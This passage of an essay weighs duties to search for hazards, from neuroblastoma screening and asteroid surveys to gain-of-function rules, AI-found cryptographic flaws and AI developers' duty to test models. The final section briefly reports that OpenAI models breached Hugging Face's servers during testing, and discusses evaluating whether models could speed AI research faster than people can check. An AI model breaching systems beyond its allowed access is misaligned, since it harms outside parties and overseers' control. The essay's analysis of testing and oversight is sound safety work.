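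PKU is about as good a case for screening as there is, but the evidence still had weaknesses. Grosse points out that the economic studies compared screened children with children who never had the diet, when they should have compared them with children who started it after symptoms appeared. That probably made screening look better than it was. People also disagreed about how many false positives the test would produce. *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening* describes how a leading journal rejected Guthrie's paper and published one implying that there would be a great many. The director of the Massachusetts programme replied that it had tested 50,000 babies without an undue number of false positives and had found 8 with PKU. Even so, Martucci, Prado and colleagues (2022) report in *An Examination of the Ethical and Legal Limits in Implementing “Traceback Testing”*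 that some children who tested positive turned out not to need the diet.

### Why most alarms about rare diseases are false

Suppose that a disease affects 1 baby in 10,000. A test has a sensitivity of 99%, which means that it catches 99% of the babies who have the disease, and a specificity of 99.9%, which means that it correctly clears 99.9% of those who do not. After a million tests, the results look like this:

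| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive test** | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,099 |
| **Negative test** | 1 | about 998,900 | about 998,901 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test misses one sick baby in a million births, but only about 9% of its positive results are correct. A more sensitive test would hardly change that, since it could find only one more case. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would cut the false alarms to about 100, and then about half of the positive results would be correct.

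With many tests, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Wilson and Jungner give an example with 20 anaemic and 80 healthy women. A generous cut-off catches 19 of the anaemic women and wrongly flags 10 healthy ones, while a stricter cut-off catches 15 and wrongly flags 2. The better choice depends on what happens to the women after a positive result. Eight more false alarms may be acceptable for the sake of four more cases if the next step is another blood test, but probably not if it is surgery.

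### Neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that begins in immature nerve tissue, and it once looked like an excellent candidate for screening. About 90% of patients pass unusual amounts of certain chemicals in their urine, so a lab can test for it with a sample from a nappy. Doctors could also cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months of age, while older children did much worse.

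Kyoto began screening infants for neuroblastoma in 1973, and Japan made the programme national in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reports that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. But survival rates can rise without anyone living longer, because some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment and screening can add these to the count. Suppose that ten children a year develop dangerous tumours and five of them die. If screening also finds ten tumours that would have disappeared, the survival rate rises from 50% to 75%, although five children still die.

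To find out whether screening saved lives, researchers had to count deaths among all the children in a population, whether or not they had a diagnosis. Woods, Gao and colleagues (2002) did this in Quebec, in *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma*, and Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002) did it in Germany, in *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*. The German researchers tested children later because they suspected that other programmes were testing too early to catch the dangerous tumours. The table includes the final death rates for both studies, taken from Woods (2021), *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*.

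| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at testing | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Children in the screening area | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Comparison group | Unscreened children elsewhere in North America | 2,117,600 children in the other ten states |
| Share tested | 91% at 3 weeks, 74% at 6 months | 61% |
| Deaths per 100,000, screening area | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000, comparison | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

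Neither study found that screening reduced deaths. In Quebec, doctors diagnosed 118 cases where they would have expected about 54, and nearly all the extra cases were in babies under one. If screening had been catching dangerous tumours early, there should have been fewer cases among older children, but there weren't.

In Germany, screening found neuroblastoma in 149 children, 3 of whom (2%) died. Another 55 children tested negative and later developed the disease, and 14 of them (25%) died. A doctor treating these children could easily have been misled into thinking that early detection was saving lives. But by then 1.3 in every 100,000 screened children had died of neuroblastoma, compared with 1.2 in every 100,000 in the comparison states. Woods explains that most of the tumours found by screening would have disappeared or been easy to cure anyway. The deadly ones often grew too fast to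 catch, did not release the chemicals, or resisted treatment even when they were small.

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused trouble. It differs from a false alarm because the child has a tumour, so a more accurate test would not prevent it. Schilling and colleagues estimated about 7 overdiagnosed cases per 100,000 children screened, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 9.2. That comes to roughly 100 of the 149 children. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* lists unnecessary treatment among the harms and says that some children died of its complications. Screening also produced false alarms, with only 52% of positive results correct in Quebec and 8.4% in Germany.

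The Japanese health ministry set up a committee in May 2003 to reconsider its programme, and three months later the committee recommended stopping it. However, a study for the ministry found that deaths from neuroblastoma were 72% lower among children who took part. Only about 10% of children had not taken part, and they may have been less healthy to begin with. The researchers wanted to check whether those children also died more often of other causes, but the ministry would not give them access to the death certificates. The committee's recommendation is supported by a later study, described by the National Cancer Institute, of deaths across Japan from 1993 to 2014, which found no substantial change after screening stopped.

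Screening for neuroblastoma shows that "actionable" has to mean more than "treatable". Doctors responded to positive results with surgery and chemotherapy, but most of the children they treated would have been better off without treatment.

### Choosing what to look for in a newborn's genome

Newborn screening programmes used to add diseases one at a time, usually when somebody developed a test. Sequencing a baby's whole genome lets programmes look for hundreds of diseases at once, so they now have to decide which findings to ignore.

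In England, the Generation Study, run by the government-owned company Genomics England with the National Health Service, aims to sequence 100,000 newborns. *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening* reports that the study covers 209 severe conditions that begin early in life, chosen because early treatment, available to everyone, could improve outcomes. The standard NHS blood test covered nine. *Semi-automated genomic newborn screening highlights complexities in reporting* lists the study's guiding principles, which a similar project in South Australia borrowed. They are recognisably Wilson and Jungner's test applied to genes. A condition must start early and cause serious illness or death, it must have an effective treatment or intervention, and scientists must be confident both that the gene causes the disease and that sequencing can reliably detect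 the faulty versions.

Screening for more conditions makes false alarms a bigger problem. If each of 209 tests wrongly flagged one healthy baby in 10,000, about 2% of all babies would get a false alarm. The Generation Study has flagged far fewer babies than that. By March 2026 it had recruited 52,000 babies and returned 36,000 results, of which 128, or about 1 in 280, indicated a possible condition (Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone*). One baby's result led doctors to a rare eye cancer early enough to change the treatment, according to Genomics England's *Baby with rare eye cancer diagnosed and receiving lifechanging treatment earlier*.

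It is too early to say whether the study does more good than harm. A gene variant predicts only that a baby may become ill, whereas a blood test for PKU detects a problem already present in the baby's body. For many of the conditions, nobody knows what share of babies with the variant will become ill, and staff interviewed for Genomics England's *Generation Study*, an interim evaluation, worried that this would make parents anxious for no reason. The neuroblastoma programmes are a warning that a count of babies diagnosed and treated early cannot show how many of them would have stayed well.

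The GUARDIAN study in New York began with 156 early-onset conditions that have established treatments. Parents could also ask about 99 neurodevelopmental disorders that cause seizures, for which doctors usually have less to offer, and most did. They may have had good reasons, since a diagnosis can spare a family years of inconclusive tests and affect whether they have another child. Grosse notes that a broad view of a test's value would include benefits like these. But these parents had already volunteered for a sequencing study, so they are probably keener on genetic information than most. Testing a baby for an untreatable adult disease such as Huntington's also takes away the child's chance to refuse the test as an adult, which is a strong reason to leave such diseases off the list.

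Governments are also still adding diseases one at a time. In December 2025 the US health department added two to its recommended screening list for newborns. One, metachromatic leukodystrophy, has a gene therapy that works best before symptoms appear. The case for the other, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is weaker because it is much less clear how far early treatment changes its course. In July 2026 the British government announced that every baby in England would be tested for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease (Department of Health and Social Care's *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth* (2026)). No drug changed the course of that disease until 2016. If screening is owed only when the result can be acted on, the duty to screen for it began when such drugs became available.

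### Asteroids

Nobody causes asteroids either, and for most of history nobody could have done anything about one. In 1998 NASA, the US space agency, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across within ten years. An asteroid that size could cause a global catastrophe if it hit the Earth. NASA reached the goal a little late, around 2010, and none of those it has found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. In 2005 Congress set a harder target: to find, by the end of 2020, 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region. Congress did not fund a survey capable of meeting the deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found less than half of an estimated 25,000. NASA plans to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027 to look for them.

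The search for dangerous asteroids began long before anyone had shown that they could deflect one. NASA first did so in September 2022, when it deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened each orbit by about 32 minutes, and NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

An asteroid is much easier to deflect if it is found early. Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second. Ignoring the complications of its orbit, the asteroid will be about 300 kilometres from where it would have been after one year, and about 3,000 kilometres after ten. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push that is useless a year before impact might be enough a decade or two before. An early search can therefore find an asteroid while there is still time to deflect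 it. Even a late warning can be useful. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was only about 20 metres wide, and nobody detected it beforehand. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and many of them would have been unhurt if someone had warned them to stay away from windows.

Asteroid surveys have false alarms too. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across. By 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size. Within a week the chance had fallen to almost nothing.

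We would expect this rise and fall from a near miss. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 400,000 kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if the Earth is on that line, the chance of a hit is about 3%. Better observations then halve the length of the line. If the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to about 6%, and if not, the chance drops to zero. So the chance can keep rising until the measurement that rules out an impact.

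The alarm over 2024 YR4 worried some people and used up telescope time, but it did no one the kind of harm that neuroblastoma screening did. Watching an asteroid harms no one, and astronomers can keep doing it until they are nearly certain where the asteroid is going. But doctors who find a tumour in a baby often have to decide whether to operate before they know how it will develop.

### Who owes the search, and why

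The shipowner had to inspect his ship because he had a duty not to drown his passengers. Nobody has a similar duty about asteroids, so any duty to search for them must be a duty to give aid. Martucci and colleagues, who are concerned with telling relatives about genetic risks, discuss the "duty of easy rescue", according to which a person who can prevent serious harm to someone else with little sacrifice ought to do so. DART cost about $325 million, or roughly a dollar per American, which seems cheap enough to qualify.

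If the duty to search rests on a duty to aid, it makes sense for that duty to depend on whether anyone can act on the result. No one can owe an impossible rescue, and a search that could never lead to a rescue is hard to describe as aid. But this reasoning does not carry over to people who are responsible for the hazard, because they can nearly always act on a bad result by stopping. The landlord can turn off her boiler and the shipowner can keep his ship in port, even if nobody knows how to repair either one. A health service may therefore have a good reason not to look when it says that nothing can be done, but the same reason is a poor one from somebody who is creating the danger.

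A duty of aid also leaves open who must provide it. In the 2005 law, Congress declared that American welfare and security require NASA's "unique competence" to be directed at finding asteroids. This appeals both to a government's duty to protect its own citizens and to NASA's being better at this work than anyone else. The first reason does not fully explain what NASA does. The places that asteroid 2024 YR4 might have hit ran from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and did not include the United States. Still, once NASA has the telescopes, warning other countries costs very little, so the duty of easy rescue covers those warnings. It is less clear that Americans should keep paying for most of a search that protects everybody, and other rich countries arguably owe a larger share.

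Before a health service starts screening, screening is a form of aid that it can reasonably decline to offer if the money would do more good elsewhere. Once it starts, it is also responsible for the false alarms and needless operations that result. That is why it can be right to demand better evidence for starting a programme than for treating a patient who is already ill.

### Looking before there is a remedy

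A serious objection to this claim is that a health service looking only for diseases it can already treat may never learn how to treat the others. To test a drug meant to work before symptoms appear, researchers must first find people who have the disease but no symptoms. Similarly, if astronomers had waited for a proven way to deflect asteroids, they would have lost 24 years of searching, and NASA might have had much less reason to build DART.

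PKU is only a partial reply. Doctors found the diet by treating a girl who was already ill, and learned that it prevented damage by giving it to the baby siblings of affected children, whom they had reason to test. So researchers can often look for a remedy without screening healthy strangers, but not always, since some diseases do irreversible damage before anyone notices them and do not run visibly in families.

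Wilson and Jungner gave a better answer by distinguishing screening, which aims to bring people to treatment, from surveys, which aim to find out how common a disease is and how it develops. Their principles apply to screening. They wanted surveys and trials to come first, because once doctors believe that early treatment works, it seems unethical to withhold it from a comparison group, and ideas about its effect pass into "the realm of folklore". Much the same happened in Japan, where so many families took part in neuroblastoma screening that hardly anyone was left to compare them with.

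The Quebec study took the better course of testing the programme before the rest of North America could adopt it. Researchers screened children in one province, compared the results with those from places that did not screen, and learned that the programme was useless. Woods cites an estimate that this spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment. But about 60 more children in Quebec than expected received a cancer diagnosis, mostly for tumours that would have done them no harm. Their parents had agreed to a urine test, and it is doubtful how many understood that the main risk was a diagnosis of this kind.

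## The claim that some dangers should not be looked for

Screening for neuroblastoma hurt some of the children doctors hoped to help, but nobody could use the results as a weapon. By contrast, if a biologist works out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread easily between people, both vaccine makers and anyone who wanted to start a pandemic could use her findings. If she never investigates, both may have to do without that knowledge.

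The landlord benefits from staying ignorant and endangers her tenants, whereas the biologist would give up a discovery by staying ignorant and might protect everyone else. A landlord who regrets a boiler check has lost only £100, but nobody can take back a recipe for a pandemic once it is public. Good's theorem does not imply that the biologist should look, because it assumes that looking leaves the facts unchanged, and producing a result that somebody might steal changes them.

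### Information hazards and useful ignorance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for such dangers, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards*. He defined it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because possible spread counts, a finding locked in a safe still poses an information hazard if a thief might get at it. Bostrom thinks people easily overlook these risks because they are often subtler than physical threats.

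The category is very broad. Bostrom's types, which the Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* lists, include spoilers, disappointment and psychological reactions, so they cover the ruined crime novel and the dread that may follow a Huntington's test. Three other types, as *Types of information hazards* defines them, matter more when the danger is to other people:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
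- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to something powerful, even if it is already known.

Secrecy works much better against data hazards than against the other two. The biologist can keep her list of mutations to herself, but if she announces that a few mutations are enough, she tells others that the search is worth their time.

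The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described how ignorance can also shield a person from threats. A threat works only on someone who can receive it and do what it demands. A robber gains nothing by threatening a bank clerk if he knows she doesn't know the combination of the safe. A laboratory has a reason to tell few of its staff how to make a dangerous virus, since nobody can force the secret out of the others. Ignorance does not protect the landlord in this way, because a boiler leaks the same amount of gas whether or not she knows about it.

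### Four choices

Someone who says that people should not look for a danger may be recommending any of these:

1. Not asking the question. The biologist works on something else.
2. Not making the dangerous thing needed to answer it. She studies wild viruses or computer models, but does not build a virus that spreads between people.
3. Not publishing the answer. She finds out, and the journals never hear of it.
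4. Limiting who may know it. She tells a few vaccine makers and health officials, and keeps the details from most of her own laboratory.

Everyone stays ignorant only if the researcher never asks the question, but then nobody gets any warning the answer would have provided. If she asks but refuses to make the virus, she may still learn a good deal, though less than she would have from an experiment. Decisions about publication and access come after she knows the answer, so they affect only what other people learn.

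People can easily argue for one of these choices and then conclude in favour of another. If a recipe would be dangerous in print, that is a good reason not to print it, but it doesn't follow that nobody should have investigated. Someone who wants the question left alone also has to explain why the milder restrictions would fail.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The gain-of-function research that worries people changes a virus or other microbe so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. In its *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the US government accepted that such studies help scientists develop countermeasures and judge which new infections could cause a pandemic. But in October 2014 it stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous, while it reconsidered the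 risks and benefits.

NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, cited a series of safety incidents at government laboratories in its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. A virus can escape from a laboratory that publishes nothing. The pause therefore rested mainly on the argument against making dangerous viruses and had little to do with information. It would have made sense even if there were no risk of terrorists using published research.

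The NIH continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause, its then director Francis Collins said, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The agency lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals one by one (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* noted at the time that some experts complained the framework did not settle how to report the findings responsibly.

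The present rules are stricter. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, federal agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes. These are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
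- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

If a project only might lead to one of these outcomes, an independent board reviews it first, normally within 90 days. The rules do not stop privately funded research, and stopping it would take further legislation.

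The 2026 policy lists information hazards among the harms that can count against a project. Yet it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. This exemption is odd if the policy is meant to limit dangerous knowledge, because a design for a new pathogen is a clear example of a data hazard. Concern about accidents would explain it better, since computational work does not expose researchers to the pathogen.

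The government also requires scientists to look for danger in their own work. They must keep checking whether a project has drifted towards a forbidden outcome, and if it may have reached one, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise such research can lose federal funding for up to five years. So even a government that wants to prevent certain experiments still wants scientists to know what their experiments are doing.

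The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories of research are broad and that stopping this work will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Both criticisms appear in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy. According to the same report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

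Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so research on it is a poor example of knowledge too dangerous to have. The case for restraint is much stronger for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in living things, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. Even there, the argument is mainly against building the microbes. The ban on recreating extinct pathogens covers the 1918 influenza virus, which a team led by an NIH scientist worked on in 2012. A ban can prevent new copies of that virus, but it is too late to stop people from learning how to make it.

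### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In mathematics, the dispute is about the knowledge itself, because there is no virus to build or to escape. Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick solution, anyone who learns it may be able to read the messages.

On 5 December, the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods.

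Two days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and added that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so exactly what it asked for is in dispute.

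The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had meanwhile argued against slowing discovery. She supports careful disclosure and close coordination with security agencies, particularly when defenders need time (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

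All three parties therefore seem to accept limits on publication and access. If the reports are right, they disagree about whether the companies should keep asking the question.

The companies' own experience supports Goldwasser. If two of them separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third presumably could too. VandeHei reports that Google has told the government of similar but lesser progress. This evidence is not conclusive, because these companies have some of the best models and have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. A temporary pause might also be useful. If thieves are more likely to steal an attack from an American company than to find one themselves, even a year's delay would give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems.

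But defenders might not have used the year. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but after the discoveries they moved the deadline to the first half of 2027. The NSA urged that national security systems move immediately. People hurried because of a warning that would not have existed without the research. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

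The commentator Graham Lovelace complains that none of the companies asked whether they should be doing this at all, and that everyone else now has to deal with the consequences. His complaint about the burden on others is fair, since banks and hospitals did not ask for this research and will have to change their systems because of it. The companies did not create the weaknesses, but they built models that make weaknesses easier to find, so they have a stronger duty than an outside mathematician to learn what those models can do and to keep them from attackers.

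### When ignorance protects people

The argument for not looking depends mainly on two conditions. Other people must be unlikely to find the answer soon, and defenders must gain less from it than attackers. The invented figures below show how the conditions combine. Attackers who have the answer do 100 units of harm, but a warning to defenders prevents some of it. If somebody looks, the answer may also leak to attackers who would not have found it themselves.

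| | Attackers find it anyway | Answer leaks | Share of harm a warning prevents | Expected harm if nobody looks | Expected harm if somebody looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to make a virus spread | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1 | 5.4 |
| The same, with a good vaccine possible | 1% | 5% | 90% | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same, with rivals close behind | 50% | 5% | 10% | 50 | 47 |
| A flaw in a replaceable code | 50% | 10% | 80% | 50 | 11 |

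In the top row, looking raises the chance that attackers get the answer from 1% to about 6%, and the warning prevents only a tenth of the harm, so it is better not to look. Either a good vaccine or close rivals would reverse that. More generally, let *q* be the chance that attackers find the answer anyway, *l* the chance of a leak if they don't, and *d* the share of harm that a warning prevents. Not looking is better only if

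(1 − *q*) × *l* × (1 − *d*) > *q* × *d*.

The left side is the harm the research adds by leaking, and the right side is the harm it prevents by warning people. The risk of laboratory accidents would be another reason not to look, and any other use for the knowledge would be a reason to look.

Nobody knows the true figures, but the cryptography case seems much closer to the bottom row than to the top one. But the result depends on people acting on the warning. If organisations are so slow to replace their codes that the warning prevents only 10% of the harm, the bottom row comes to 49.5 instead of 11, and the research achieves almost nothing.

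For pathogens, the argument against looking is strongest when an experiment is difficult, few laboratories would attempt it, and a vaccine would come too late. It is much weaker for changes that may soon arise naturally, because a warning could be valuable even if no attacker ever learns of it.

### Sincere and convenient appeals

Clifford's shipowner could have used this argument too, by saying that an inspector's report would show saboteurs where the hull was weak. But he could have had the ship inspected in confidence or kept her in port. If he did neither and sold tickets, we would have good reason to think he was worried about the cost of repairs.

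How people act on the danger in the meantime is therefore better evidence of their sincerity than what they say. Someone who believes an answer is too dangerous to find will usually take precautions against the bad answer, and will accept secrecy if that is enough, whereas someone who doesn't want to know tends to carry on as though the answer were good. Who loses by the ignorance also matters. The biologist gives up a discovery, while the shipowner saves money and leaves the risk with his passengers.

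Someone who sincerely fears misuse should also be selective about what they withhold. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), affected no system in use. In December it withheld findings that do affect cryptography in use. This is roughly what one would expect from a company worried about attackers, whereas a company worried about embarrassment would be more likely to withhold whatever reflected badly on it, dangerous or not.

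Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that this knowledge is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. The obvious remedy is to show the finding to someone who can judge the danger and has nothing to gain from hiding it. The American rules on pathogens attempt this by barring conflicts of interest on the review board and requiring it to report publicly each year. In cryptography, the NSA has the expertise but is not disinterested, because it breaks codes and may want to keep a weakness for its own use. Its public call to replace the vulnerable systems counts against that suspicion, since a weakness is much less useful to a code-breaker once everyone has stopped using the systems that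 contain it.

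## Whether AI developers have a duty to test for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing their models and then had to decide whom to tell. A developer can avoid that decision by releasing a model without testing what it can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is an early argument against releasing models untested.

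Shevlane and colleagues argue that developers need to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities because training improves many abilities at once, and the results have often surprised developers. A model that can help a chemistry student may also be able to help a poisoner, although nobody set out to teach it that. Shevlane and colleagues also call for "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. They want the results of both kinds of test to guide decisions about training, release and security. In their view, developers should assume the worst about how people will use a model and treat it as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm in the wrong hands.

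Their paper is mainly about how to govern AI. The moral argument for a duty to test resembles the one about Clifford's shipowner and has four premises:

1. The developer creates the hazard.
2. Strangers bear the risk and have not agreed to it.
3. Only the developer can test the model before its release.
4. Testing costs little beside the harm it might prevent.

### How well the premises hold

A developer creates the hazard in the sense that it builds the model and decides to release it. But a model cannot start a pandemic by itself, and in many of the feared cases someone else must choose to misuse it. A shipowner whose hull gives way has no such person to blame. Still, some dangers don't require a malicious user. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that in July OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers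 share models, during testing.

The premise about strangers is stronger for AI than for Clifford's ship. The emigrants had bought tickets, while most of the people who would die in an AI-assisted pandemic would never have dealt with the developer. Strangers also stand to gain from AI, for instance through better medicines, and nobody asks the whole world's permission before releasing a useful technology, which is a fair reason not to require everyone's consent. But a developer that justifies the risk by the benefits needs some idea of how large the risk is.

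How a developer releases a model affects who else can test it. People can use a closed model only through the company's service, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so outsiders can test it freely after its release. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. V4 looked roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but lagged behind them on some that CAISI had committed to in advance, including one on hacking.

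Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer lets them. This matters most for open models, because testing them after release is much less useful. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 10 units of harm a month for 20 months, and somebody discovers the danger after one month. The company can withdraw a closed model and limit the harm to 10 units instead of 200, but people keep their copies of an open model, so the harm may still reach 200 unless the discovery helps defenders. Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told Nolan that once a model's weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as an advantage for customers, as it is for many of them, but it also means that the last good time to test is before release.

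Testing is cheap compared with building a large model. Many tests are sets of questions or exercises that a company can reuse on its next model. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe the model for help with known weapons. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 advanced chips in its own data centres, and a company with that much hardware could presumably afford to hire eleven experts. Delaying a release may cost the company more than the experts do, since a competitor can release its own model in the meantime.

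Testing can also be dangerous, as Hugging Face learned. A detailed record of which weapons instructions a model got right would be an information hazard. These dangers justify testing carefully and keeping some results private, as Meta did when it ran its most sensitive evaluations on isolated computers, but they are a poor reason to release the model untested, because the public will then run similar experiments with fewer precautions.

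### Patient, shipowner or asteroid survey

| | Patient at risk of Huntington's | Shipowner | State that surveys asteroids | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the hazard? | No | Yes, by sending the ship to sea | No | Yes, though misuse also needs a user |
| Who bears the risk? | Mostly the patient, sometimes relatives | Passengers who do not know of his doubts | Everybody | Mostly strangers |
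| Who can look? | The patient, with a clinic's help | The owner | Any state with good telescopes | The developer before release, and others if it lets them |
| Cost of looking | Perhaps years of dread | A fee and perhaps a lost voyage | Large, but small per taxpayer | Modest for a large company, plus delay |

The patient is least like an AI developer, because her right not to know concerns her own body and future, and a company has no comparable life to protect from bad news. A company may fear the effect on its share price, but nobody thinks the shipowner's fear of the bill for an overhaul excused him.

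The shipowner is the closest comparison to an AI developer, because he chooses to put other people at risk and can stop. Like him, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it has no remedy for a dangerous capability, because it can withhold the model.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, Clifford's shipowner had specific doubts about a ship he knew to be badly built, whereas a developer may have no sign that its new model is dangerous. The asteroid survey is a better guide here, since it is reasonable to search the sky without any sign of an approaching asteroid when a single one could kill millions. Second, a surveyor knows what a rotten hull looks like, but when a tester fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model, the model may be unable to give one or the tester may have asked badly. A duty to test therefore has to include a serious effort to bring out whatever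 the model can do, which specialists call elicitation.

### What nine companies have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what developers have disclosed about their tests. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. In the table, "AI research" means tests of whether a model could build more advanced AI or greatly speed up that work, possibly faster than people could check the results.

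| Company and model | Risk-assessment grade | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion |
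| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion | Tests and conclusion |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D− | Tests, no risk level | Tests, no risk level | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | No details of any tests | One score, not part of a risk assessment | No mention |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | No mention | No mention | No mention |
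| Mistral, Large 3 | F | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Some of the companies that tested for biological and chemical dangers found worrying results. Meta concluded that Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High capability, one level below the most serious in its policy. Anthropic could not say confidently whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, so it required stronger protections. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below its alert threshold.

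In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, the model had to answer three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures written by experts. Twelve people with doctorates took the same test, and the 80th-percentile score among them was 36.4%. A model that outscores them on a written test might still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Researchers can check this with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial for the model in the table, although Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version of Opus.

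The index's reviewers also criticised the timing of some tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Employees can misuse a model and thieves can steal it before its public release, so testing just before release may come too late to prevent these harms.

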